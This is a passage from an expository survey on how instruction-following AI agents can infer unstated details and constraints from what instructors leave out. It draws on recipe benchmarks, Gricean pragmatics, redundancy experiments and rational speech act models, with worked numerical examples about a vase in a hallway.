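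In one video, the cook rubs spices onto a pork shoulder and then places "the pork shoulder" in a slow cooker. The correct answer for what goes into the cooker includes the pork and all the spices. OpenAI's GPT-4o left out the spices when it had only the video.

The table gives the F1 scores for foods that the instructions leave implicit.

| Model | Input | What | Where/with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 45.5 | 47.3 |
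| GPT-4o | Video | 43.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (large version) | Text | 50.5 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2-VL (small version) | Both | 22.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (small version, with extra training) | Both | 59.2 | 56.2 |

GPT-4o did better with text alone than with video alone, and best with both. The extra training, on about 2,500 other recipes that GPT-4o had labelled with the help of worked examples, more than doubled the small model's scores.

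Part of the small model's lead over GPT-4o may reflect the format of its answers rather than a better understanding of the recipes. Its extra training taught it to answer in the form the researchers wanted. In one case, GPT-4o answered "dressing" where the researchers wanted the dressing's ingredients, and they counted this as an error, though a cook would have accepted it. The tests also took place before February 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

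### When several fillers fit

The recipe researchers mostly assumed that each gap has one right answer. Roth, Anthonio and Sauer (2022) dropped this assumption in *SemEval-2022 Task 7*, a competition for language systems. They used sentences from the how-to website wikiHow that an editor had later clarified by inserting a word or phrase. In a guide to choosing a hair salon, for example, "Call and ask questions" became "Call the salon and ask questions".

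For each sentence, the researchers kept the editor's insertion and added four alternatives from a language model, chosen to differ in meaning. Crowdworkers then rated from 1 to 5 how much sense each filler made in the guide. An average of 4 or more counted as plausible, 2.5 or less as implausible, and anything between as neutral.

On average, 1.84 of the five fillers were plausible. This number depends on which alternatives the language model generated, so it doesn't show how many readings a typical instruction has. In an earlier pilot, people accepted "the salon", "the number" and "the owner" as things to call, but rejected "a friend".

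The best system put 68.9% of the fillers in the right category, while individual crowdworkers agreed with the average rating 79.4% of the time. The same system's answers also predicted with 75.2% accuracy whether a sentence had at least two plausible fillers, which is useful for an agent deciding whether to ask a question.

However, an agent doesn't always need to ask which of two plausible fillers was meant. "Call the salon" and "call the number" lead to the same phone call. But if the choice is between "call the salon" and "call each salon", an agent that guesses wrong will make too many calls or too few. Roth and colleagues did not measure how often the plausible fillers conflicted in this way.

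### How a purpose narrows the choice

Sometimes the instructor gives a reason that lets the reader infer the missing detail. "Cut the square in half" leaves out where to cut, and any straight line through the centre will do. "Cut the square in half to make two triangles" leaves only two possible cuts, the diagonals. If the instruction ended with "to make two rectangles", the cut would have to run parallel to a side. In both cases, the reader works out the direction from which cuts would produce the stated result.

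The purpose of a phone call could also indicate how many salons to call. "Call to compare prices" implies more than one, while "call to confirm your appointment" implies only one.

A reader also has to work out whether the purpose given in an instruction is a separate step. If the instruction is "cut the square along a diagonal to make two triangles", the cut itself makes the triangles. Someone told to "heat the oven to bake the potatoes" still has to bake them. Both instructions have the same form, so the reader needs to know something about squares and ovens to tell the difference.

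### Gaps that leave no trace

When an instruction leaves out an object that its verb requires, readers can tell from the sentence what is missing. "Add milk" leaves them asking what to add it to, and a program with a list of verb patterns can detect the same gap. Omitted tools such as a spoon can't be detected this way, because grammar doesn't require a recipe to mention them.

Unlike a missing object, a missing constraint doesn't show in the wording. "Take these boxes to the spare room" has an object and a destination, and the verb "take" doesn't require any mention of what the agent must not break on the way. The sentence would be the same whether or not there was a vase in the hallway. In the crab recipe, any reader can tell that "serve immediately" lacks an object, but nothing in the wording prompts the cook to ask whether a guest is allergic to shellfish.

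## Two opposite readings of silence in the theory of conversation

An agent can learn from an omission only by thinking about the speaker and what they could have said instead. In lectures at Harvard in 1967, Paul Grice described how listeners do this, and most later theories start from the part he published as *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975).

### Grice's maxims

People who talk to each other usually have some purpose in common, and each expects the other to contribute whatever that purpose requires at the time. Grice called this the *cooperative principle*. He divided it into more specific rules, or *maxims*, about being truthful (quality), clear and brief (manner), informative (quantity) and relevant (relation). The last two matter most for silence. There are two maxims of quantity:

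1. Make your contribution as informative as the purpose requires.
2. Do not make it more informative than that.

The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Grice compared the maxim of quantity to helping someone mend a car: if they need four screws, you should hand them four, not two or six. He wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but added that the scheme had to be widened to cover directing what other people do, which includes giving them instructions.

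Listeners use the maxims to work out what a speaker means but doesn't say, which Grice called an *implicature*. They assume that the speaker is cooperating and ask what the speaker must think for the remark to make sense. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by knew the garage was shut, so the driver assumes that it is, or may be, open. In another, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know how good the student is at philosophy and that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes from the omission that the student is no good at it.

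The passer-by and the teacher each left out something their audience cared about. The driver inferred that everything was normal, while the reader of the reference inferred that there was nothing good to say.

### Two arguments from the same principle

The same assumption of cooperation supports opposite conclusions about the boxes and the vase. An agent could reason about the order of the boxes like this:

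1. The instructor is cooperating, and so tells the agent whatever the agent needs to know to do the job properly.
2. Nobody can guess which order another person prefers, so if the order mattered, the agent would need to hear about it.
3. The instructor did not mention the order.
4. Therefore the order does not matter.

The argument about the vase runs differently:

1. The instructor is cooperating, and so does not tell the agent more than the agent needs to know.
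2. Everyone knows that people want their vases intact, and the instructor can count on the agent to know it too.
3. A warning would therefore tell the agent nothing useful.
4. Therefore the instructor would have said nothing even if the vase mattered a great deal.

How to interpret silence depends on what the agent already knows. If the agent could learn of a preference only from the instructor, silence is evidence that the instructor has none. But if the agent would know about the preference anyway, silence is expected however strongly the instructor feels.

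The argument about the order gives the agent a new belief, but the argument about the vase only stops it from drawing a wrong conclusion. The belief that the vase matters has to come from knowledge about people and vases, which the agent cannot get from the instructor's silence.

Grice had doubts about the second maxim of quantity, which is not to give more information than is needed. Saying too much may only waste time, and the maxim of relation might already rule it out, since a warning that nobody needs is hardly relevant. But he also noted the danger that listeners may look for some particular point in the extra information.

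The argument about the order also depends on what the instructor knows. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The listener concludes that the speaker does not know the town, not that the town is unimportant. An instructor who has never thought about a feature is in a similar position to the speaker.

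### Horn's two principles and Levinson's three

Grice noticed that similar wording can produce opposite inferences. If someone says that a man "is meeting a woman this evening", listeners assume she is not his wife, mother or sister. But if someone says, "I broke a finger yesterday," listeners assume the finger was the speaker's own.

The linguist Laurence Horn explained such pairs with two opposed principles in *Toward a New Taxonomy for Pragmatic Inference*, a 1984 paper reprinted in 1999 (Horn). The *Q principle* is to say as much as you can, and the *R principle* is to say no more than you must. Each limits the other. The Q principle serves listeners, who want information, and lets them infer that what the speaker didn't say is not so, which is why they conclude that the woman is not the man's wife. The R principle saves the speaker effort and lets listeners fill in whatever is usual,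 such as that the finger is the speaker's own.

Horn decides between them mainly by the wording. A short, ordinary phrase suggests an ordinary situation, while a long or odd phrase suggests an unusual one if the speaker could easily have used a shorter phrase. In an example from Grice, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song. Readers wonder why the reviewer didn't just write "sang", and conclude that the performance was terrible.

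This test works for the singer example, but it doesn't separate the woman example from the finger example, because both phrases are short and ordinary. Listeners tell them apart because they know that people mostly break their own fingers, and that a man could be meeting any of many women.

Stephen Levinson, another linguist, proposed three rules of thumb in 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* words them as follows:

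- Q: "What isn't said, isn't."
- I: "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified."
- M: "What's said in an abnormal way isn't normal."

Levinson illustrated the rules with a set of toy blocks and the sentence "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube." A listener can infer from the Q rule that there is no cone on the cube, because the speaker would have mentioned it. The listener can infer from the I rule that the pyramid rests directly on the cube, since that is what people normally mean by "on." The Q rule requires a small set of alternatives that speaker and listener both have in mind, such as cones, pyramids and cubes. If the rules conflict, Q overrides M, and M overrides I.

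Levinson regarded these inferences as presumptions that listeners can make before taking in the whole sentence. Later experiments leave some room for automatic inferences but, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, suggest that reasoning plays a larger role than researchers first assumed.

### Applying the rules to the boxes

The instructor could have named one of a few other rooms instead of "the spare room", so by Levinson's Q rule the boxes do not go in the kitchen. The Q rule doesn't cover the vase. English has no common verb that means "take without breaking anything", so an instructor who says "take" hasn't passed over an obvious alternative. By the I rule, the agent should then take the boxes in the ordinary way. This is the right result, because the ordinary way leaves vases standing.

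It also gives the right answer about the order, though for an unexpected reason. No common verb means "take in order of size" either, so the strict Q rule doesn't apply. The agent can choose any order because people who move boxes don't usually follow a fixed one. Among professional movers who always load the heaviest box first, the same silence would mean that the agent should do so too.

The strict Q rule doesn't apply to most features of a job. Loosening it to cover anything the instructor might have added would support the argument that the order doesn't matter, because the instructor would have mentioned it if it did. But the loosened rule would also wrongly imply that the vase doesn't matter, since "mind the vase" is no longer than "biggest one first".

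Circumstances can make silence informative about more features. Suppose the instructor fills in a removal firm's form but leaves blank the spaces for loading order and fragile items. The form brought both subjects to the instructor's attention, so the blanks are more like choices. The movers could reasonably conclude that nothing in the house needs special packing. They still couldn't conclude that they may knock over a vase, because the form covers special treatment, not ordinary care.

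### When someone states the obvious

If people normally leave out what is obvious, a listener should find it odd when someone mentions it. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested this with 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one, John, who often goes to the grocery store, comes home with groceries and talks to his roommate Susan. She then tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers rated how often they thought John usually paid, on a slider from 0 ("never") to 100 ("always"). Other readers answered the same question about a version that ended before Susan spoke to the other roommate.

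The three experiments, each with 700 people, differed only in the wording of the remark. The last column of the table shows each drop divided by the typical spread of the ratings, using figures from Ryzhova (2026), *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Remark | Rating without it | Rating with it | Drop | Drop in standard deviations |
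|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 | 0.55 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 | 0.47 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 | 0.25 |

Being told that John had paid made readers less sure that he usually paid. The drop was significantly smaller when the remark ended in a plain full stop, perhaps because readers then had less reason to think Susan was making a point.

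The exclamation mark alone can't explain the result. When Susan said, "He got some apples!", the rating for how often John bought apples hardly changed, going from 40.8 to 42.5. The remark about paying also had little effect when the story had already said that John was usually broke and didn't usually pay, with his rating going from 48.0 to 45.7. The more predictable the action, the more a mention of it tended to lower the rating.

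These averages hide large differences between readers. Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, repeated the experiment with 193 people and asked them to explain their ratings. The overall drop was again about 13 points, from 85.7 to 72.6. But 80 people drew the inference in at least four of their six explanations, and their average rating was 34 points lower for stories with the remark. Another 51 consistently did not accept the inference, and their ratings barely differed. In 71 of the 1,158 explanations, the reader considered the inference and then rejected it.

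Ryzhova's dissertation examined possible reasons for these differences. Occupying people's attention or memory with a second task had no reliable effect on the inference. There was some evidence that people who scored higher on reasoning tests drew it more often, possibly because they were better at thinking of an explanation. For example, readers of a story about Mary, who ate at a restaurant, suggested that she usually ordered only drinks or was short of money.

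Spelling out the obvious can therefore suggest something extra. Suppose the instructor says, "Take these boxes to the spare room, and don't break the vase." The agent may wonder whether the vase is unusually valuable, or whether the last person to carry boxes knocked it over. If there is a lamp beside the vase and the instructor had mentioned neither, the agent could have assumed that both needed ordinary care. Once the instructor has started to list things to protect, leaving out the lamp looks more like a choice. Lawyers know this as *expressio unius*, the principle that to mention one thing is to exclude others.

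This application to instructions is an extrapolation. Kravtchenko and Demberg's readers were judging a character's habits from an overheard remark, not following instructions. Redundancy is also often harmless. Ryzhova gives the examples of reminding a child to wear a hat, repeating directions to someone who is hard of hearing, and explaining something obvious to a class. In these cases the listener can see the reason for the redundancy. An instructor who adds "I tell everyone this" after mentioning the vase gives the agent a similar explanation.

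### Why nobody can list everything

The philosopher John Searle argued that an instructor who accepts these side effects still cannot state every requirement. An order's *conditions of satisfaction* are whatever has to happen for someone to have carried it out. In *Literal meaning* (1978), Searle argued that the literal meaning of a sentence often fixes these conditions only against a background of assumptions, and that no sentence could contain all of those assumptions.

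Searle's best-known example is a restaurant order, for a hamburger in the 1978 paper and for a steak with fried potatoes in a 1992 version. The customer who orders the steak assumes, without saying so, that the waiter will not deliver it to the customer's house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets. The customer could add "and not in concrete", but the other ways to get the order wrong are endless. Each addition also depends on further assumptions. If the instructor adds "without breaking anything" to the request about the boxes, the agent still has to know that a snapped piece of packing tape doesn't count.

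Some philosophers would reply that a steak encased in concrete does satisfy the literal order, and that the order just didn't fully state what the customer wanted. Much of the philosophy of language depends on this distinction between the literal meaning of a sentence and what the speaker wants, but it makes little difference to a waiter, who has to know in either case that the customer doesn't want the steak in concrete.

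The jurist Francis Lieber had made a similar point in the 1830s. In his *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, a housekeeper gives a servant some money and says, "Fetch some soupmeat." The servant understands that the money is for the meat and is not a present. He also understands that he should buy the kind of meat the household normally uses for soup, at a fair price, from the usual butcher or somewhere else convenient, and that he should bring back the change and give the meat to the family rather than keep it. Lieber argued that if the housekeeper had spelled all this out, her specifications would have needed further specifications, without end. Lawyers still discuss the example, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quoted it in connection with an American appeals case in 2013.

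Yet Lieber thought that the servant, given common sense and good faith, would have no trouble, and might interpret the order so quickly that he didn't notice doing it. This suggests a reply to the more pessimistic conclusions one might draw from Searle. A set of assumptions can be endless and still be predictable. There are endlessly many sums, but two people who can add will agree on sums that neither has seen before. In the same way, the servant only has to answer the questions that come up, such as whether to walk ten miles to a cheaper butcher, and he can do that without a list of everything the housekeeper assumes.

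Some evidence suggests that people do agree on such things. Almost all of Miller's readers supplied the same missing step for people who were not over 50. Kravtchenko and Demberg cite 1979 work by Bower, Black and Turner, in which people recalling stories about everyday activities had trouble telling the actions a story mentioned from those it only implied. But these are favourable cases. Kravtchenko and Demberg deliberately chose activities that vary little between cultures, so the high ratings for paying the cashier don't show that people agree as much about how to run a household.

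The soup order is easy because the housekeeper and the servant make the same assumptions and those assumptions are true. A servant from a household that makes soup only from fish might buy the wrong thing. If the usual butcher has closed, even a servant who knows the housekeeper well has to decide what she would want instead.

### How strong each inference should be

Grice admitted that an implicature can be indeterminate. When several explanations would make sense of a remark, and the list of them is open-ended, the speaker may have implied only that one of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists this indeterminacy as a general problem for theories built on conversational principles. It adds that the principles clash and predict inferences that people don't make.

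Even when the direction of an inference is clear, these theories don't settle how strong it should be, which depends partly on the speaker. In an experiment in *Tell me something I don’t know*, people got to know two speakers, one more informative than the other. When they later completed sentences for both, they wrote more informative endings for the more informative speaker. By the same logic, an agent should infer more from an omission when the instructor usually specifies everything than when the instructor seldom specifies anything.

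An agent that has to act needs to know how strong the inference is. With the weights used earlier, the short cut past the vase saves three minutes, worth 3 points, but costs 50 points if the instructor minds about the vase. If p is the probability that the instructor minds, the short cut is better on average only when

50p < 3, or p < 0.06

The agent would have to be more than 94% sure that the instructor doesn't care. Grice's first maxim of quantity might justify taking silence as some evidence of indifference, but Grice, Horn and Levinson offer no way to tell whether silence should lower the probability that the instructor cares from 99% to 95% or to 5%. Later researchers have turned these ideas into numerical models of speakers and listeners, and *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* applies one to redundant remarks like Susan's about John.

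## Calculating what silence means

Grice's listener asks why a cooperative speaker chose these words and not others. To answer numerically, the listener needs a rule for how speakers choose their words. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) proposed a simple rule, which grew into a family of models called the *rational speech act framework*. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes the general version.

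### Three equations

The framework has a literal listener (L0), a speaker (S) and a pragmatic listener (L1):

L0(s | u) ∝ true(u, s) × P(s)

S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln L0(s | u) − cost(u)])

L1(s | u) ∝ S(u | s) × P(s)

Here u is an utterance, s is a possible state of the world, and P(s) is how likely the listener thought s was beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities are the values of the right-hand side for every option, scaled to add up to 1.

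The *literal listener* uses only dictionary meanings. The term true(u, s) is 1 if utterance u is true in state s and 0 if it is false, so this listener only rules out the states where the utterance is false. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right state and that take little effort. The sharpness of the speaker's choice, α, works like β for routes down the hallway. The higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. The *pragmatic listener* infers the state from the utterance by considering how likely the speaker would have been to say it in each state.

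*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) points out that the speaker's rule contains three of Grice's maxims, since it favors utterances that are true (quality), informative (quantity) and low in cost (manner).

Sumers and colleagues illustrate the framework with Alice, who says, "I ate some of the cookies." Suppose there were three cookies, and the listener thinks she is equally likely to have eaten one, two or three. Suppose also that "some" and "all" take equal effort to say, and that α is 1.

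1. "Some" is literally true of one, two or three cookies, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/3. "All" would make the literal listener certain of three.
2. If Alice ate all three, "all" is three times as good as "some", so she says "some" only a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, "all" is false and she always says "some".
3. The pragmatic listener hears "some" and compares 1, 1 and 1/4. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9.

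The probability that she ate all the cookies has fallen from 33% to 11%. If α were 2, it would fall to about 5%.

Frank and Goodman tested the idea with sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If a speaker says "blue", the model favours the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". They asked 263 people to bet on which object the speaker meant, and the average bets correlated at 0.99 with the model's predictions. The correlation was 0.87 without the easy cases, in which the model predicted 0 or 100.

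### The vase in numbers

The same steps work for the vase. This example is original, and its numbers are invented and on a different scale from the earlier table of weights. Like the speakers that Sumers and colleagues model, the instructor now wants to get a good result rather than to give the agent an accurate belief.

Before hearing the instruction, the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the instructor cares about the vase. A broken vase lowers the utility of an instructor who cares by 10. Saying "mind the vase" lowers any instructor's utility by 1 and always works. Choice sharpness, α, is 1. The instructor thinks there is a probability d that the agent will take care without being told.

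| | Value of silence | Value of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor who cares | −10 × (1 − d) | −1 |
| Instructor who doesn't care | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the instructor expects a careful agent, with d = 0.95.

1. For an instructor who cares, silence is worth −10 × 0.05 = −0.5, and a warning is worth −1.
2. That instructor stays silent with probability e^−0.5 / (e^−0.5 + e^−1) = 0.607 / 0.974 = 0.62.
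3. An instructor who doesn't care stays silent with probability e^0 / (e^0 + e^−1) = 1 / 1.368 = 0.73.
4. After silence, the probability that the instructor cares is (0.9 × 0.62) / (0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.73) = 0.88.

The agent has learned almost nothing from the silence. Suppose instead that the instructor expects a careless agent, with d = 0.2. Silence is worth −8 to an instructor who cares, so that instructor stays silent with probability 0.0003 / 0.3682, or about 0.0009. Given silence, the probability that the instructor cares is then (0.9 × 0.0009) / (0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.73), or about 0.01, so the agent is nearly certain that the vase doesn't matter.

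An instructor who never thought of the vase says nothing about it, whether or not they would care. Silence then has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the answer stays at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

| What the instructor assumed | Chance that a caring instructor stays silent | Chance that a silent instructor cares |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.95 | 62% | 88% |
| d = 0.8 | 27% | 77% |
| d = 0.5 | 1.8% | 18% |
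| d = 0.2 | 0.09% | 1% |
| Never thought of the vase | 100% | 90% |

Silence is informative only to the extent that an instructor who cared about the matter would have mentioned it. This covers both arguments drawn from Grice, since d is low for the order of the boxes and high for the vase.

The size of the possible damage matters as much as d. If the vase were worth 100, a 5% risk would carry an expected loss of 5, the same as a 50% risk to the ordinary vase, and silence would cut the probability that the instructor cares to 18%. That figure is misleading because it allows only two values for the vase, 100 and nothing. Suppose instead that 10% of instructors don't care about the vase, 80% value it at 10, and 10% value it at 100. With d = 0.95, silence cuts the chance that the vase is worth 100 from 10% to 0.3%, but the chance that it matters at all only drops from 90% to 87%. The agent can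 conclude that the vase is probably not worth 100, but it should still walk round it.

The percentages also depend on α. With α at 1, an instructor who doesn't care about the vase still warns the agent 27% of the time, which is hard to believe. With α at 5, that falls below 1%, and the 77% in the table drops to 6%. As α rises, the instructor comes closer to warning whenever the expected damage is greater than the effort, which here means whenever d is below 0.9. According to Scontras and colleagues, α generally has no direct theoretical meaning, and most models use values between 0 and 20. The direction of the inference is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size.

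### When the two sides guess differently

So far the agent has known what the instructor expected of it. Now suppose the instructor expects a careful agent (d = 0.95) and doesn't mention the vase, but the agent thinks the instructor expected a careless one (d = 0.2). The agent reasons that anyone who cared about the vase would have mentioned it. Using d = 0.2, it correctly calculates a 1% probability that the instructor cares, so it takes the short cut. But 88% of silent instructors who expect a careful agent do care about the vase.

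The opposite mistake wastes only a few minutes. If the instructor expects a careless agent and says nothing, the vase almost certainly doesn't matter, but an agent that wrongly assumes d = 0.95 will walk around it anyway.

Agents can take care by default or treat silence as permission, and either approach can work if instructors expect it. In the first case, instructors have little need to give warnings, so we can infer little from their silence. In the second, instructors who care learn to give warnings, and silence comes to mean permission. Problems arise when an instructor used to careful agents uses one that treats silence as permission, so it is important to measure how careful people expect machines to be.

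Milli and Dragan (2019) proved a related result in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and tries to work out whether it may step on the grass. It already knows that it may use the pavement. If the grass were allowed, a person who was teaching the robot would walk on it to show this. A robot that expects a teacher therefore takes a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden. But someone who is just walking might choose the pavement even if the grass is allowed.

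Assume that the person and the robot want the same outcome. The four possible pairs then rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. a teacher and a robot that expects a teacher
2. a teacher and a robot that expects an ordinary person
3. an ordinary person and a robot that expects an ordinary person
4. an ordinary person and a robot that expects a teacher

Each robot responds in the best way to the kind of person it expects. With a person who is teaching, a robot that expects teaching therefore does at least as well as one that expects an ordinary person, and with an ordinary person the reverse is true. Teaching, by definition, doesn't make things worse for a robot that expects an ordinary person, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person. It follows that a robot that reads too little into a teacher's behaviour does at least as well as one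 that reads too much into an ordinary person's.

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people moving through a simple grid. The robot that expected teaching guessed slightly worse even when people knew a learner would see their demonstration, though the difference was not statistically significant. The proof and the experiment are about whether people are teaching, so they support caution about silence only by analogy.

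An agent that doesn't know d can allow for several values. Goodman and Frank describe a version of the framework in which the listener considers different types of speaker, weighting each by its probability. If d is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.2, a caring instructor stays silent about 31% of the time, and silence lowers the probability that the instructor cares, but only to 79%. Most caring instructors who stay silent expected a careful agent.

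### What the speaker knows

Speakers can also leave something out because they don't know it. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) tested whether listeners allow for this. Fifty people read short stories. In one, Laura's company receives letters that almost always contain cheques, and three letters have come today. She says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three of them, and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with cheques to show how confident they were in each.

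When Laura had looked at all three letters, people took her "some" to mean "not all" and bet much less on three cheques than on two. This gap disappeared when she had looked at only one or two letters. A speaker who hasn't looked at every letter doesn't know enough to say "all", so listeners can't infer anything about the total from her not saying it.

A second experiment, with another 50 people, used numbers. When Laura had looked at two of the three letters and said that one had a cheque inside, people bet more on a total of one cheque than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. This makes sense because she had seen a letter without a cheque, which ruled out three, but the unopened letter could still contain a cheque.

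Some participants suspected that Laura knew about the unopened letters anyway. The main analysis of the first experiment left out answers from people who weren't confident that her knowledge was as the story implied, which removed over a third of the answers for partly informed speakers. An extended model that used everyone's answers and accounted for their suspicions still correlated at 0.95 with the average bets.

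Unlike Laura's listeners, who knew which letters she had opened, an agent carrying boxes usually can't tell whether the instructor thought of the vase. Even a small chance that they didn't greatly changes what the agent can infer from silence. Suppose that in the worst case, d = 0.2, there is a 10% chance that the instructor didn't think of the vase. A caring instructor is then silent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0009 = 0.1008, and an indifferent one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.757. The probability that a silent instructor cares rises from 1% to about 54%. This assumes that people who care are as likely to forget the vase as people who don't. If caring makes people more likely to think of it, the figure would be somewhat lower.

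### Instruction-following machines

In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) added this kind of reasoning to programs that follow directions, including directions that MacMahon and colleagues had collected in virtual buildings. They trained one neural network, a basic listener, to turn directions into routes and another, a speaker, to turn routes into directions. The listener proposed up to 40 routes, and the speaker calculated how likely someone describing each route would be to use the words in the given directions. The program then chose the route with the best combined score from the two networks.

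One instruction was to walk along the blue carpet, passing two objects. The basic listener passed two objects but went too far and ended at a sofa. The combined program stopped earlier, because a person describing the longer route would probably have said "go to the sofa".

In one version of the test, the speaker network raised accuracy on single sentences from 68.4% to 71.6%, and on longer directions from 24.8% to 34.1%. The gain on single sentences didn't come just from using more networks, because twenty listener networks reached only 68.5%, while ten listeners and ten speakers reached 71.6%. In three other settings, with instructions about moving or mixing objects, the gains were 2.3 points, 1.8 points and zero.

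These programs were small by today's standards, and the researchers scored only whether a program reached the right final state. A program could infer where to stop from the fact that an instruction didn't mention a sofa, but the test provided no evidence about unmentioned things the program should avoid breaking.

Large language models make similar inferences without a separate speaker network. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues tested three models released in 2025 on building structures from coloured blocks (*When Contextual Inference Fails*, 2026). One simulated speaker, Pia, left out a colour or a number only when the builder could correctly copy it from the previous structure. The other, Lisa, also left out such details when copying them would be wrong, as it was in 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions. With Pia, GPT 5.1 filled the gaps as intended 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and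 Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%.

The models distinguished between the speakers, reporting less confidence after Lisa's incomplete instructions. In a second experiment, they could ask a question, which took 5 points off their score. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Copying the missing detail earns 10 points with Pia but loses an average of 3.3 with Lisa, while asking earns a net 5 with either. A builder should therefore ask Lisa but not Pia. Instead, the models either asked too many questions regardless of the speaker or kept guessing when they were unsure.

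### Which other sentences count

The speaker in these equations chooses from a list of utterances that someone has to supply. Goodman and Frank say that how people arrive at the alternatives is an open question, and Scontras and colleagues report no settled method for choosing them.

The choice can reverse the result. In the vase calculation, the instructor could only warn the agent or say nothing. Suppose the instructor can also say, "Don't worry about the vase," which takes effort worth 1, and that the careful route wastes time worth 2. With d = 0.95, an instructor who doesn't care about the vase now has a good reason to speak, because an agent told nothing will probably take the careful route. That instructor stays silent only 26% of the time, compared with 65% for one who cares. Silence therefore raises the probability that the instructor cares from 90% to 96%, whereas without the extra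 sentence it would have lowered that probability to 89%.

Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, examined a similar reversal. Mary and Peter usually go out together. Asked which people on a list came to a show, someone answers, "Mary did." The speaker could have said "Mary and Peter" or "Mary but not Peter". If everyone expects Peter to come, a speaker who knows that he came can save effort by leaving him out, while one who knows that he stayed away has more reason to say so. In the basic model, leaving Peter out makes it more likely that he came if

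ln(p / (1 − p)) > cost of "Mary but not Peter" − cost of "Mary and Peter"

where p is the probability, before the answer, that Peter came too. With costs of 1 and 0.5, this happens whenever p is above 62%.

People didn't interpret such answers this way in the experiment by Cremers and colleagues, although prior expectations did affect what speakers chose to say. The models that fitted best treated "only Mary" as one of the meanings of the sentence itself. The basic model failed here, but that failure may not carry over to the vase. Someone asked who came is expected to give a complete list, as is someone filling in the removal firm's form, but someone asking for boxes to be moved isn't expected to list everything they value.

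There are partial solutions. Goodman and Frank suggest using grammar to restrict the alternatives, and a modeller can also include unlikely sentences but penalize them heavily. The speaker network that Fried and colleagues trained can calculate a probability for any sentence, so nobody has to list the alternatives. But it learns from what people say, so it would need many examples of people mentioning or not mentioning vases to be useful in the hallway.

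### Whether people reason this way

A second objection is that real listeners may not do these calculations, even roughly. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of picture game as Frank and Goodman to compare the full model with a literal listener, which knew only the meanings of the words and which objects people were likely to talk about. Across three experiments, the full model fitted the listeners' answers well, but no better than the literal one. This makes the original correlation of 0.99 weaker evidence for the full model.

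Longer chains of reasoning seem rarer still. Some picture games require the listener to think about a speaker who is thinking about a listener who is thinking about a speaker. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, designed games to measure how deeply each person reasons, and Goodman and Frank report that about 15% of players showed signs of deeper reasoning. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* (2023) adds that people can score well on such games without reasoning in the intended way.

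Defenders reply that the framework describes the problem a listener has to solve and what a good answer looks like, not the mental steps the listener takes. Goodman and Stuhlmüller also assumed only one level of reasoning about the speaker, and that assumption fitted the bets about Laura's letters well. Listeners also seem to adjust to the speaker's ability. According to *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025), they interpret a message differently depending on whether they believe it comes from a child or an adult.

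An agent can do the calculation itself, so it matters less whether human listeners reason this way. But the agent still needs instructors to choose their words roughly as the speaker's equation predicts. Sikos and colleagues found that speakers in the picture games were informative, even though listeners rarely took advantage of it. Those speakers were choosing a word for an object in front of them, however, which is much easier than remembering everything that could go wrong on the way to the spare room. If an agent had assumed that the surgeons teaching colonoscopy were weighing the value of each sentence against the effort of saying it, it would have concluded that most of the decisions they left out were unimportant.

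## What instructors believe about a machine listener

To interpret silence about the vase, an agent needs to know d, the instructor's estimate of the probability that it would take care without being told. The studies below give only indirect evidence about what people expect a machine to work out for itself. They compared how people word things for different listeners, or examined what people typed to chatbots over time, without asking people to estimate d.

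### Adjusting to other people

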